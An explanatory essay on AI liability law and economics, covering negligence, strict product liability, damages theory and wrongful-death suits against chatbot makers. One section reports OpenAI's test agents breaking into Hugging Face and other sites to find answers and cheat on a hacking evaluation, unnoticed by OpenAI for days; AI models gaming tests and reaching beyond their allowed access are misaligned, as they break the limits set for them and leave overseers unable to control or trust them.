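# Does legal liability for deaths caused by AI change what companies build?

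## What does it mean to make a company answer for a death caused by AI?

Legal liability is the obligation to answer in law for harm. A liable company may have to pay the people it injured, pay a penalty to the state or, in the gravest cases, face criminal punishment. Courts and legislatures long ago worked out these rules for surgeons, carmakers and drug companies, and they are now deciding how to apply them to artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems are already used in life-critical settings, where a wrong output or action can kill someone. They drive cars, help hospitals sort patients, and talk with people who are thinking of suicide. The Washington Post's *Who takes responsibility for AI?* reports that hundreds of millions of people use chatbots and that many of them ask for health advice.

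### One death and its legal consequences

Suppose a hospital buys a triage tool, software that ranks emergency department patients by urgency using their notes and vital signs. The company that trained the tool is its developer, the usual term for whoever trains or builds an AI system. The hospital is the deployer because it puts the tool to use. One company can be both, as OpenAI is when it offers ChatGPT to the public. A woman arrives with pain between her shoulder blades. Her aorta is tearing, but the tool ranks her nineteenth in the queue, the nurse accepts the ranking, and she dies after four hours in the waiting room. Prompt surgery would probably have saved her.

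Her family can turn to tort law. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person, or the family of someone killed, can sue, whether or not it is also a crime. Each US state has its own tort law, though an essay in the legal publication Lawfare describes these laws as closely related. Most American tort liability rests on negligence, which the Duke law professor Keith Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, defines as a failure to take reasonable measures to prevent or mitigate a harm. The family would have to show that the hospital or the developer owed the woman reasonable care, fell short of it, and thereby caused her death. The hospital might have relied on the tool without first trying it on its own past cases, or the developer might have sold it without warning that its tests had shown the tool underrated this condition. In California, neither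 could argue in its defence that the AI itself caused the harm, because a statute in force since January 2026 bars that argument, according to the business news service PYMNTS. But the family would lose a negligence claim if both had taken every reasonable precaution.

The family could also sue over the tool itself under product liability, the rules that make producers and sellers pay for harm from defective products. In America, product liability is only partly strict liability, though people often equate the two. Strict liability means the defendant is liable for harm however careful it was. Porcaro gives the example of a company blasting with dynamite, which must pay for damage from debris whatever precautions it took, because debris may land somewhere unexpected regardless. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that since 1998 the leading guidance for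 American judges has assessed design defects by weighing a design's risks against its usefulness, which is closer to negligence. A badly designed triage tool would probably fall under that test. The European Union has gone further towards strictness, and from 9 December 2026 its rules will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

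If the family wins, the court awards compensatory damages, which are meant to make up for losses such as the woman's earnings, the cost of the funeral and, in many places, the family's bereavement. It may add punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Courts generally reserve these for conduct worse than carelessness, so a developer that hid its test results might have to pay them.

A regulator could act whether or not the family sued. Any fine would go to the state, and the regulator could impose one for a broken rule even if nobody was harmed. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, regulators can already fine companies that fail to disclose certain AI interactions. But Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that the more consequential rules, for high-risk systems, have yet to take effect.

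Prosecution is the rarest outcome and the hardest to achieve. Most serious crimes require mens rea, a guilty state of mind, and a prosecutor would have to prove that the people who built, sold or used the tool had it. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told senators in September 2026 that autonomous systems raise difficult questions for criminal statutes that depend on proving human intent (reported in Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

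All of this law serves two purposes: compensating the family for its loss and deterring companies from making tools that would harm future patients. It can achieve one without the other. A public fund that paid every bereaved family out of taxes would compensate well and deter nobody, while a large fine can deter companies even if the family gets nothing. Whether liability changes what companies build is a question about deterrence.

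### A bill for each death

The case for liability as a safety measure is that companies respond to costs. Suppose the developer could spend four more months testing its tool on patients with rare conditions. The salaries and lost sales would appear in its accounts, but the deaths prevented would not, unless the developer had to pay for such deaths. Liability gives the developer its own reason to look for failures, and it knows better than any official where to look because it knows the product better. Nobody has to write a rule for triage software or rely on the developer's conscience. Axios stresses that the incentive is to find risks and build protections before release, when they can still save someone.

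Another essay in Lawfare gives a practical reason to favour product liability in particular. Product liability focuses on defects in the product, so a court doesn't have to start with the developer's internal practices, which are often hard for outsiders to examine.

Some advocates of liability would accept losing certain products. The Guardian's *AI and Liability* (2026) argues that companies may be unable to run AI doctors or lawyers at a profit if they must answer for what those systems say and do, and adds, "We’re OK with this outcome." On this view, hospitals should not use a triage tool if the company running it cannot afford to pay for the tool's mistakes.

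The rival approach is to ask companies to align their systems, which means trying to make them do what their developers and users intend and avoid harm. Such appeals can involve three things: safety research, such as work on training models to behave well and detecting when they don't; published frameworks, in which developers set out the dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them; and voluntary pledges. In the autumn of 2026 AI leaders signed a "constitution" under which they would police themselves. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection and competition agency, dismissed it, saying that self-regulation by big technology companies had been "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

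A developer that expects to pay damages for deaths may well spend more on alignment research, because that research is one way to prevent them. The two camps therefore overlap more than they seem to. They disagree about whether a company will do enough of this research because it has promised to, or only because failure is expensive.

### The Hugging Face incident and the calls for liability

The argument intensified in July 2026 after an incident in which no deaths were reported. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, detected an intruder in its systems and suspected an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little human direction. The following week, OpenAI said that the agents were its own. It had been testing the hacking abilities of several models, including one that was unreleased, and the models had broken into Hugging Face to find information that would let them cheat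 on the test. ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as seeing "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

According to Liu, Chris Painter, who heads the evaluation group METR, later testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that roughly 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. Porcaro, citing Reuters, adds that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible. The stolen material was fairly harmless, mostly test answers, but people were alarmed that a leading developer had lost track of its own systems.

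Calls for liability followed quickly. Porcaro wanted courts to apply strict liability to harm done by advanced AI, as they do with blasting or nuclear waste, and thought that stiff financial penalties might do more for safeguards than "voluntary convenings". Ohm urged senators to consider strict liability where an AI agent causes injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Senator Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the hearing, said, "if you break it, you pay for it." He and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill for civil and criminal liability over hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). In the House, Lori Trahan proposed making it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). In Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product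 Liability*, the journalist Josh Marshall argued that AI repeats an old failing of Big Tech, which has left other people to bear the costs it created for a quarter of a century.

The most surprising defender of product liability was David Sacks, an investor who was the White House's AI "czar" until March 2026 and then co-chaired the President's council of science advisers. On the weekend of 12 and 13 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development and an exemption from antitrust law so that rivals could discuss it. Sacks replied that the companies were free to slow down and should ask for nothing in return. "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability," he wrote (quoted in Talking Points Memo). He had criticised the approval idea since the summer, calling it "a DMV for AI", after the American offices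 that issue driving licences, and describing long queues of models waiting for permission while China pressed ahead (Fortune, 2026).

Sacks accepts some rules. According to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese account of his Bloomberg interview that Monday, he agrees with Khan that developers bear product liability for their models, and he welcomes transparency and audit standards if the auditors are independent.

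Supporters of liability disagree about whether it requires new law. Sacks, a Trump adviser, and Khan, one of Big Tech's fiercest critics, both hold that existing law already reaches AI companies. Khan says that even prosecuting their chief executives would take no new legislation (Wright 2026, *A Reminder From Lina Khan*). Hawley and Trahan want new statutes, and Weil wants three changes to the law (Weil 2026, *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*). Supporters also disagree about whether liability should replace regulation. The AI researcher Gary Marcus supports liability but objects to its use as an argument against rules, since aviation has both (Marcus 2026, *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*).

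### From the death to the design

For the woman's death to change the triage tool, someone has to notice that the death was avoidable, and someone has to trace it to the tool. The family then has to sue, or a prosecutor has to bring charges. The defendant has to pay, and the cost has to reach the people who decide how the tool works. If each of these five steps happened four times in five, which is an invented and generous figure, the cost would reach those people in only about a third of such deaths (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

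A death caused by AI may go unnoticed in a hospital, where sick people die anyway and a torn aorta looks like a sufficient explanation. Hugging Face detected its intruder, but OpenAI's agents had hijacked two other sites in May, and OpenAI disclosed neither case until outside researchers found them, according to *MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* (2026). OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose them. The AI transparency laws of California, New York and Illinois require reports only of "critical safety incidents", which involve more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, or deception that materially raises catastrophic risk. One death in a waiting room is far below the casualty threshold.

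Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that secrecy about testing and safety measures at many AI developers makes it hard to establish liability when harm occurs. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, is more hopeful. She told Axios that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court can infer fault from the circumstances without examining the software. That seems right for cars, but fault is harder to infer in the triage case because the nurse, the crowded department or the disease itself could also explain the death.

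**Suing.** Hugging Face chose not to sue OpenAI. By the end of September an advocacy group had sued, but Liu reports that it asked for a court order forbidding further intrusions, not for damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". Families of the dead have stronger reasons to go to court, and Axios counted a dozen suits against OpenAI over wrongful death and other harms. They may wait a long time for a result. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Hawley asked why Congress should not simply let people sue AI companies. Marcus answered that litigation can take a decade or more, and Hawley replied that the threat alone is powerful. He has a point only if the threat is credible, and the law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence while the industry is still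 working out what reasonable care means. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

In practice, damages are limited to what the defendant or its insurer can pay. A start-up that sells triage software may have little money or insurance, and a large enough disaster could exceed what a much bigger company could pay.

**Reaching the designers.** The family may find it simplest to sue the hospital, which did not design the tool. The developer then loses money only if the hospital passes the cost back or stops buying. PYMNTS reports that sellers and deployers of AI are already negotiating over who bears such losses, although their contracts do not bind consumers or regulators. If the developer built the tool on another company's general-purpose model, the flaw may come from a firm the hospital has never dealt with. Even a developer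 that pays in full may settle through its lawyers and pay from a general budget, and the engineers who set the ranking may never hear of the case.

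## How is the prospect of paying for deaths supposed to change a design?

Economists usually start by assuming that none of those five steps fails, so the full cost of every death reaches the people who design the tool. A fairly simple theory, about half a century old, predicts how much a profit-seeking developer would then spend on making its tool safer. Most of the arguments about the theory concern what happens when the steps fail.

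### The Hand formula

The usual starting point is *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case about a barge decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor while the man in charge of it was ashore, and it lost its cargo and sank. Judge Learned Hand used a formula to judge whether the owner had been careless in leaving the barge unattended. B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the loss if the accident happens. Someone who skips the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L.

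Suppose an extra month of testing on patients with torn aortas would cost the triage developer $1m and have a one-in-five chance of preventing a death. If that death counts as a loss of $13m, P × L is $2.6m, which is more than the testing would cost, so a developer that skips it is negligent. If the chance is one in twenty, P × L is only $650,000, and the developer can skip the testing without being negligent.

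In *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, Feldman and Kim note that law-and-economics scholars treat the *Carroll Towing* opinion as the first use of cost-benefit analysis to decide negligence. They argue that Hand's own test differs somewhat from the one economists now use in his name. The modern version, which the testing example follows, compares the cost of each further step of care with the harm that step would prevent.

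### Care and activity

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) models what firms do under each of the two main liability rules. In the simplest version of the model, a firm spends x on care, and the more it spends, the lower the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The total cost to society is x + p(x)h. The best level of care, x*, minimizes this total. At that level, one more dollar of care would reduce expected harm by exactly one dollar.

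Under strict liability the firm pays for both care and expected harm. Its total cost is the same as society's, so it chooses x*. Under negligence the court sets a standard of reasonable care, and the firm pays for an accident only if it spent less than the standard. Suppose the court sets the standard at x*. A firm that meets it pays only x*. A firm that spends less must also pay for all the expected harm, so its total cost is x + p(x)h. Because x* minimizes that sum, the total is at least x* + p(x*)h, which is more than x*. The firm therefore spends x* under negligence too.

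Shavell's entry *liability for accidents* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008) credits Brown with first proving such results in 1973. It adds the condition that courts must set the standard of care correctly. For a triage tool, a court would have to know how quickly deaths fall as testing increases, which even the developer may not know. Under plain strict liability, the court only has to value the harm.

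A badly chosen standard can also reward precautions that don't reduce harm. Wentworth (2023), in *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, complains that doctors order needless tests to protect themselves in court, while hospitals are unreliable about routine measures, like handwashing, that protect patients. He would make hospitals liable for any harm that occurs on their watch, so that only reducing harm would save them money. An AI developer could likewise spend its safety budget on documents that look good to a jury.

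Negligence and strict liability differ in how they affect the activity level, meaning how much of a risky activity a firm does rather than how carefully it does it. Shavell gives the example of careful drivers, who still kill some pedestrians. A careful driver doesn't pay for those deaths under negligence, so he will drive even when he has little reason to. Strict liability makes him pay for all of them, so he drives only when the trip is worth the risk. It also adds the expected cost of injured pedestrians to taxi fares, so people take fewer rides. For the triage developer, activity means how many hospitals it sells to, and whether it sells the tool for uses in which even a carefully designed version will sometimes kill.

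Shavell gets different results when the victim is a customer. If customers knew how dangerous each product was, liability would be unnecessary, because they would pay more for the safer one. But if they know only the average danger, a firm that makes its product safer can't charge more for it, so no firm does. Strict liability solves this for ordinary losses, since customers who expect full compensation don't need to judge the risk. Shavell concedes in a footnote that this reasoning doesn't hold for death. Nobody can compensate the dead, so a customer who underestimates a fatal risk still takes on more of it than she would want, whatever her family later receives.

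Victims and users can often reduce the danger too. A nurse can question an odd ranking, and a hospital can keep the tool away from cases it handles badly. The usual liability rules can get both sides to take proper care. But Shavell proved that no rule based on care and harm also gets both sides to choose the right activity level, meaning how much they do the risky activity, because each side would have to bear the whole loss. In practice, the loss should fall on the side whose activity is more important to control.

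American courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. In *A Fundamental Error in the Law of Torts*, Shavell (2018) thinks it is sensible to require danger but a mistake to require that the activity be uncommon. Porcaro compares advanced AI with blasting, but hundreds of millions of people use chatbots while few use dynamite, so a court that took the second requirement seriously would struggle to call chatbot use uncommon.

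### A worked example

Suppose the triage tool causes 20 deaths a year across all the hospitals that use it. For $60m a year, the developer could employ doctors around the clock to check the tool's doubtful rankings, which would cut the deaths to five. At an assumed $13m per life, the 15 lives saved are worth $195m, more than three times the cost of the doctors. If the developer had to pay $13m for every death, it would hire them.

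Now suppose the average award is $5m and only half the deaths lead to payment, so each death costs the developer $2.5m on average. Under strict liability, the precaution reduces its bill by 15 × $2.5m, or $37.5m. That is $22.5m less than the doctors cost, so the developer does not hire them.

| Rule | Developer's yearly cost without the precaution | Yearly cost with it | Lowest average award at which the precaution pays |
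|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $50m | $72.5m | $8m |
| Negligence | $50m | $60m | $6m |

The $8m in the table is the award at which the 15 deaths the doctors prevent would cost the developer $60m, if it paid for half of them. Under negligence, an award of $6m is enough, because a developer that hires the doctors is not liable for the five remaining deaths either. It avoids paying for any of the 20 deaths, and 20 × ½ × $6m is $60m. At the assumed award of $5m, neither rule gives the developer enough financial reason to hire the doctors.

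Negligence gives the stronger incentive even though it is the laxer rule, but it could easily lose that advantage. Families have to prove carelessness, so fewer would win. If the share of deaths that lead to payment fell from a half to less than three-eighths, awards would have to exceed $8m to make hiring the doctors worthwhile. Families also have to convince the court that a reasonable developer would have hired the doctors, and that carelessness caused the death. If courts could identify the five patients who would have died anyway, a careless developer would pay for only 15 deaths, and the award needed would go back up to $8m.

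Even after the developer has hired the doctors, strict liability has an advantage over negligence, because it can drive a tool that does more harm than good off the market. Five patients a year still die, a loss of $65m at the assumed value of a life. Suppose that, leaving those deaths aside, the tool is worth $40m a year more to everyone than it costs to run, including the doctors' pay. Society would then be better off without it. Under negligence, the careful developer pays nothing for the five deaths and goes on selling. Under strict liability with full damages, it would owe $65m a year. Customers would not accept a price rise large enough to cover that, so it would withdraw the tool. The Guardian article accepts this result when it concedes that AI doctors might prove unprofitable.

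This reasoning goes wrong if the $40m doesn't count the patients saved by faster sorting. A developer that pays for every death it causes but cannot charge for the deaths it prevents will sell too little of a tool that saves lives overall. The same would be true of a driverless car that killed people, but fewer than human drivers do.

### The damages multiplier

When some deaths never lead to payment, economists' standard remedy is for the court to divide the damages by the chance that the defendant has to pay. In the example, the court would award $26m ($13m divided by ½) in each case that succeeds. The developer would then expect to pay $13m per death, as in the ideal case, and would hire the doctors to save $195m. If only one death in five led to payment, the award would be $65m.

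Juries would not have to get these numbers exactly right. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an AXRP podcast interview, the Touro law professor argues that a company's incentives depend on what it expects to pay when it decides to take a risk. Errors in individual cases have little effect on those incentives if they are not biased in one direction.

American law has no general rule that applies the multiplier. Punitive damages come closest, but Weil explains that a plaintiff must first show malice or recklessness, and that the Constitution limits how far punitive damages can exceed compensatory ones. A developer that made an ordinary mistake and escaped half the resulting suits would therefore owe no extra damages in the other half.

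The formula is also hard to use because the court has to estimate the chance of payment, and the record omits deaths that nobody traced to the tool. If the court estimates one in five when the true chance is one in two, the developer expects to pay two and a half times the harm and may withdraw a useful product.

### What a court pays for a death

In the worked example, the size of the award is a problem as well as the chance of payment. The $5m award is far below the $13m used as the value of a life, and wrongful death law tends to produce this kind of gap.

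American officials value the prevention of a death by what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $14.2m to prevent an average of one death. That sum is called the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently puts it at $14.2m for analyses with a base year of 2025. The department raises the figure for inflation and real incomes. It was $9.1m for 2012 and $13.2m for 2023, which is close to the $13m in the example. At $14.2m each, the 15 lives would be worth $213m.

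In most American states, wrongful-death damages cover what the survivors lost, but not what life was worth to the person who died. Weil calls this a "weird quirk of tort law" and says it is a large part of why awards tend to be lower than regulators' figures.

The shortfall varies with the victim. The death of a 40-year-old surgeon with three children causes large financial losses, while the death of a retired man who lives alone causes almost none. If a triage tool does worse on elderly patients, the developer saves less by fixing that flaw than by fixing one that kills people in mid-career, even if both flaws kill equally often. An official who assigned every life the same value would treat the two flaws alike.

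Juries sometimes award well above the official figure. A commenter on Wentworth's post cited a verdict over Johnson & Johnson's talcum powder of $25m for each of 22 plaintiffs, excluding punitive damages. But the developer in the example responds to the average cost per death across all 20 deaths, including the half that cost it nothing.

### Charging more than the harm

The multiplier makes a company's expected payment equal to the harm it causes. In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua argue that for AI it may be right to charge more than that. They model products that a person and an AI control together, such as self-driving vehicles. Either the person or the AI can cause an ordinary accident that hurts a third party. The AI may also pose a risk of harm so large that full liability is impractical. In the model, a liability rule can influence how much autonomy the AI has and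 how much research goes into its safety.

In the version published in The Economic Journal, Chen and Hua find that raising AI liability for ordinary losses above the actual harm can reduce excessive autonomy and leave society better off, even when it discourages research. A court cannot collect the cost of a catastrophe from the firm, but it can charge the firm more for every ordinary accident. This works rather like a tax on autonomy, giving the firm a reason to leave more decisions to people. For example, a triage developer might sell a tool that suggests a ranking to the nurse instead of one that reorders the queue by itself.

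If the firm's research reduces the AI's risks in general, a well-designed liability rule can produce the right amount of both autonomy and research. If the firm can aim its research at the extreme risk alone, liability cannot get both right, and regulation that limits the extreme risk can do better. This makes sense because research that prevents only catastrophes doesn't reduce what the firm pays for ordinary accidents.

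Weil's proposal for punitive damages has the same limit. He wants courts to award extra damages when an AI system does modest harm in a way that could have been far worse, because after a catastrophe nobody could sue or collect. The extra damages would be largest where precautions against the modest harm would also have reduced the larger danger. If the two harms have nothing in common, extra damages for the modest one give the company little reason to prevent the larger one.

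Wentworth would reject most such surcharges. He argues that liability is better than a ban because a company can pay for the harm and carry on if its product is worth more than the damage. A railway whose sparks sometimes burn a farmer's crops should pay for the crops and keep running if the trains are worth it. Punitive damages large enough to force a change of behaviour remove that choice. He allows one possible exception, for harms that are common but lead to few claims, which is the argument for the multiplier. Chen and Hua's surcharge would not qualify, because it is meant to discourage autonomy that the firm would otherwise choose. But Wentworth's railway can pay for the worst fire it is likely to cause, and his objection is weaker for a company whose worst accident would cost more than everything it owns.

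### The uneasy case against product liability

Shavell's 1980 model assumed that the legal system costs nothing to run. Thirty years later, he and the Stanford economist Mitchell Polinsky counted those costs and became sceptical about much of product liability. They argue in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that lawsuits should be credited only with the safety they add to what companies would provide anyway.

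Companies often have reasons besides liability to make products safe. Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% after seven people died from contaminated capsules in 1982, and Audi's American sales dropped 69% after reports that its cars accelerated without warning. Regulators also require many precautions. Polinsky and Shavell cite studies of small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine that found no measurable gain in safety as product liability suits multiplied. Insurance already covers many victims' losses.

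They weigh these modest benefits against the cost of litigation. They estimate that for every dollar a victim receives, the parties and their insurers spend about another dollar on legal and administrative expenses. These expenses also raise prices, which deters some worthwhile purchases. In their example, a widget costs $10 to make and does $1 of harm on average, and each side's expected legal costs are 40 cents. The widget then costs its buyer $11.80 in all, so someone who values it at $11.50 won't buy it, even though they value it at more than its true cost of $11. They conclude that product liability may well do more harm than good for many widely sold products.

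In the triage example, the value of liability depends heavily on the other pressures on the developer. Suppose awards average $8m and the developer hires its doctors. Under strict liability, half of the five remaining deaths still lead to payment, so families receive $20m a year and the lawsuits cost about another $20m. Those legal costs are reasonable if the threat of liability led the developer to hire the doctors, because they produce a net gain of $135m. If the developer would have hired them anyway to protect its reputation, the $20m in legal costs buys compensation for a few families but no extra safety.

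Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, replied that this argument holds lawsuits to a stricter test than markets or regulators. Consumers may learn of a danger only after it has killed many people. Defective Firestone tyres probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the recall. Lawsuits also help markets and regulators work, since they uncover facts that journalists report and regulators act on. A legislature that abolished the suits could not assume that markets and regulators would work as well without them. Any overlap between lawsuits and regulation is as much an argument for cutting regulation as for cutting lawsuits.

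Goldberg and Zipursky's most damaging objection is that none of the studies of aircraft, cars and vaccines measured how safe the products would have been if nobody could sue. The studies looked only at what happened when courts moved from negligence to stricter product liability. The two law professors also point to interviews from 1983 in which executives of large firms said that product liability influenced their designs more than regulation or reputation did. The same interviews suggested that lawsuits often give designers no clear idea of what to change. Apart from deterrence, Goldberg and Zipursky value a person's right to make the company that wronged her answer for it, which neither a fine nor a fall in sales provides.

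Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, denied that they wanted to abolish liability for all widely sold products. They complained that their critics had not cited a single study in which product liability reduced accidents, and had called the case for it easy without discussing legal costs. They also argued that if governments can change the rules, liability should be compared with better regulation rather than with no regulation, and that better regulation would leave even less need for lawsuits.

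The studies cannot show that companies would be just as careful if nobody could sue. But Goldberg and Zipursky offer little evidence of how much safety the suits add, and litigation has real costs. *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer*, from the Cato Institute's magazine, also warns that courts find innovations harder to judge than familiar products, and that a bias against novel risks could discourage products that are safer overall.

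The sceptics' argument depends on conditions that AI does not always meet. Polinsky and Shavell expect reputation to be a weak incentive when harms are hard to trace to a product, appear years later or stay hidden, and a death in a crowded waiting room is hard to trace to an AI product. They also rely heavily on regulation to make products safe, as it does for aircraft and medicines, but the EU's main rules for high-risk AI are not yet in force. A general-purpose chatbot fits their argument better in one respect, because it is well known and newspapers will report the deaths that people connect with it.

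They also think the case for liability is stronger when a company injures strangers, such as fishermen after an oil spill, because strangers cannot punish it by taking their business elsewhere. A pedestrian hit by a driverless taxi is a stranger, while the taxi's passenger is a customer. The woman in the waiting room is closer to the pedestrian, because the hospital chose the triage tool and she may not have known that it was ranking her.

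## When does the law treat an AI system as a defective product?

The family of the woman in the waiting room could bring a product claim even though she never bought the triage tool. California's Supreme Court extended strict product liability to bystanders in 1969, and other courts followed. The family would have to show that the tool is a product, that it was defective and that the defect caused her death. Even if they showed all three, the developer could raise a defence.

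### Is it a product?

Judges developed product liability for physical goods such as cars and bottled drinks, and software did not fit it well. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), from a law journal at the University of Minnesota, notes that courts have typically viewed software as a service. A company that provides a service is usually liable only if it was careless.

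Much software also conveys information, and American courts are reluctant to treat information as a product because doing so could endanger free speech. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to choose which mushrooms to eat. A federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to the ideas in a book. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, and suggested that software might be treated like the charts. The triage tool seems closer to a chart, while a chatbot that answers a question about mushrooms is closer to the encyclopedia.

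The first major ruling on a chatbot came on 21 May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The company runs Character.AI, where users talk to AI characters. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. He had allegedly become obsessed with one of the characters. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company argued that strict product liability could not apply because its chatbot was software, not a tangible good. Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Florida, let the product claims go ahead, treating Character.AI as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. The lack of an age check is plainly a feature of the app, but a conversation about suicide is harder to classify because the app is designed to produce conversation.

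Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, a stage at which the judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. The National Law Review reports that she later refused to let the defendants appeal early. Her decision is influential, but other courts don't have to follow it.

Judges have disagreed about whether software unrelated to AI counts as a product. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan cites a 2025 Missouri appeals court ruling that Lyft's ride-hailing app is a product. A federal judge in California decided in 2023 that some design features of social media platforms are products too. But in October 2023 a California state judge dismissed the product claims against the platforms while allowing a negligence claim to continue, as the judge recounts in *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024). Despite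 that dismissal, a California jury found in March 2026 that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, much less a defective one, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. In February 2026, California courts began coordinating a dozen suits against the company under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), but the title does not settle whether ChatGPT is a product. In April, a federal judge let a suit proceed over a man who killed his mother and then himself. That ruling, reported in the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't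 be halted* (2026), concerned the suit's overlap with the state cases and did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

### Three kinds of defect

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's design, such as a hairline crack in one bottle out of a million. The maker is liable for the defect no matter how careful it was. Software rarely has this kind of defect because every copy is normally the same, though a hospital that received a corrupted file might have a claim. The family might argue that the developer designed its tool to put torn aortas near the top of the queue, so ranking one nineteenth departs from the design. But every hospital's copy would share that flaw, and courts usually treat a flaw in the whole product line as a design defect.

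A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger that the maker knew or should have known about. This may be the family's simplest claim, because if the developer's tests showed that the tool underrated torn aortas, the family would not have to explain how the model works to show that the developer should have warned the hospital.

Design defects are the most difficult kind, and American states use two main tests for them. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This works well in some chatbot cases, since jurors can see without an engineer's help that a chatbot should not encourage a child to commit suicide. But the test is a poor fit for the woman's case, because she had no expectations of a tool she may not have known about.

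The test can work even less well when the user causes the harm. Ramakrishnan cites a 1998 case in which a federal appeals court rejected a claim against a fertilizer maker after a bomber turned fertilizer into a weapon. The plaintiffs could not show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. A judge who applied the same reasoning to the Florida State shooting would have to ask whether ChatGPT was less safe than the gunman expected.

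The other test weighs risk against utility. Under California's standard jury instruction, jurors consider how serious and how likely the potential harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and disadvantages would have been. Once the family has shown that the design was a substantial factor in the death, the developer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks, which is an important advantage for plaintiffs. In states that follow the 1998 guidance for judges, the family would have to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a practical change that would have made the tool safer.

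This comparison of costs and harms is close to Learned Hand's formula. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) observes that notions of reasonableness now govern most of product liability.

### An alternative design for something nobody wrote

A plaintiff's engineer can propose an alternative design for a car by drawing the fuel tank somewhere other than where the carmaker chose to put it. But nobody chose most of what a language model does. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which an automated process adjusts by trial and error during training. Ramakrishnan describes them as "discovered rather than designed". An alternative design for the weights would require another training run, and nobody could be sure how the new model would behave before training it.

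People do design other parts of the system. They write the system prompt, a set of standing instructions to the model, and decide whether the model remembers past conversations and when a filter should end one. For example, if the model endorsed a user's delusions, a plaintiff could object to a system prompt that instructed the model to put great weight on pleasing the user.

Families have also pointed to alternatives in OpenAI's own technology and earlier products. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, allege that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. Their *First Amended Complaint* pleads defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence, so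 they could still win if one theory fails. eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose* reports that another family, whose son died of an overdose, alleges that GPT-4o gave more direct guidance on drugs, whereas earlier versions of ChatGPT had sometimes refused.

These are good arguments on feasibility, because a company can hardly call a safeguard impractical if it has already built one. They are weaker on a safeguard's disadvantages. A filter that ends every conversation about suicide might also cut off people who would benefit from talking, and a jury would have to weigh that. In federal court, the rules of evidence also generally stop plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove that the original product was defective. This rule exists so that companies don't put off repairs for fear of lawsuits.

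If families win mostly by arguing that filters, prompts and memory were defective, companies will have more reason to improve those parts than to change how they train the model, because it is harder to prove that a safer way to train it existed.

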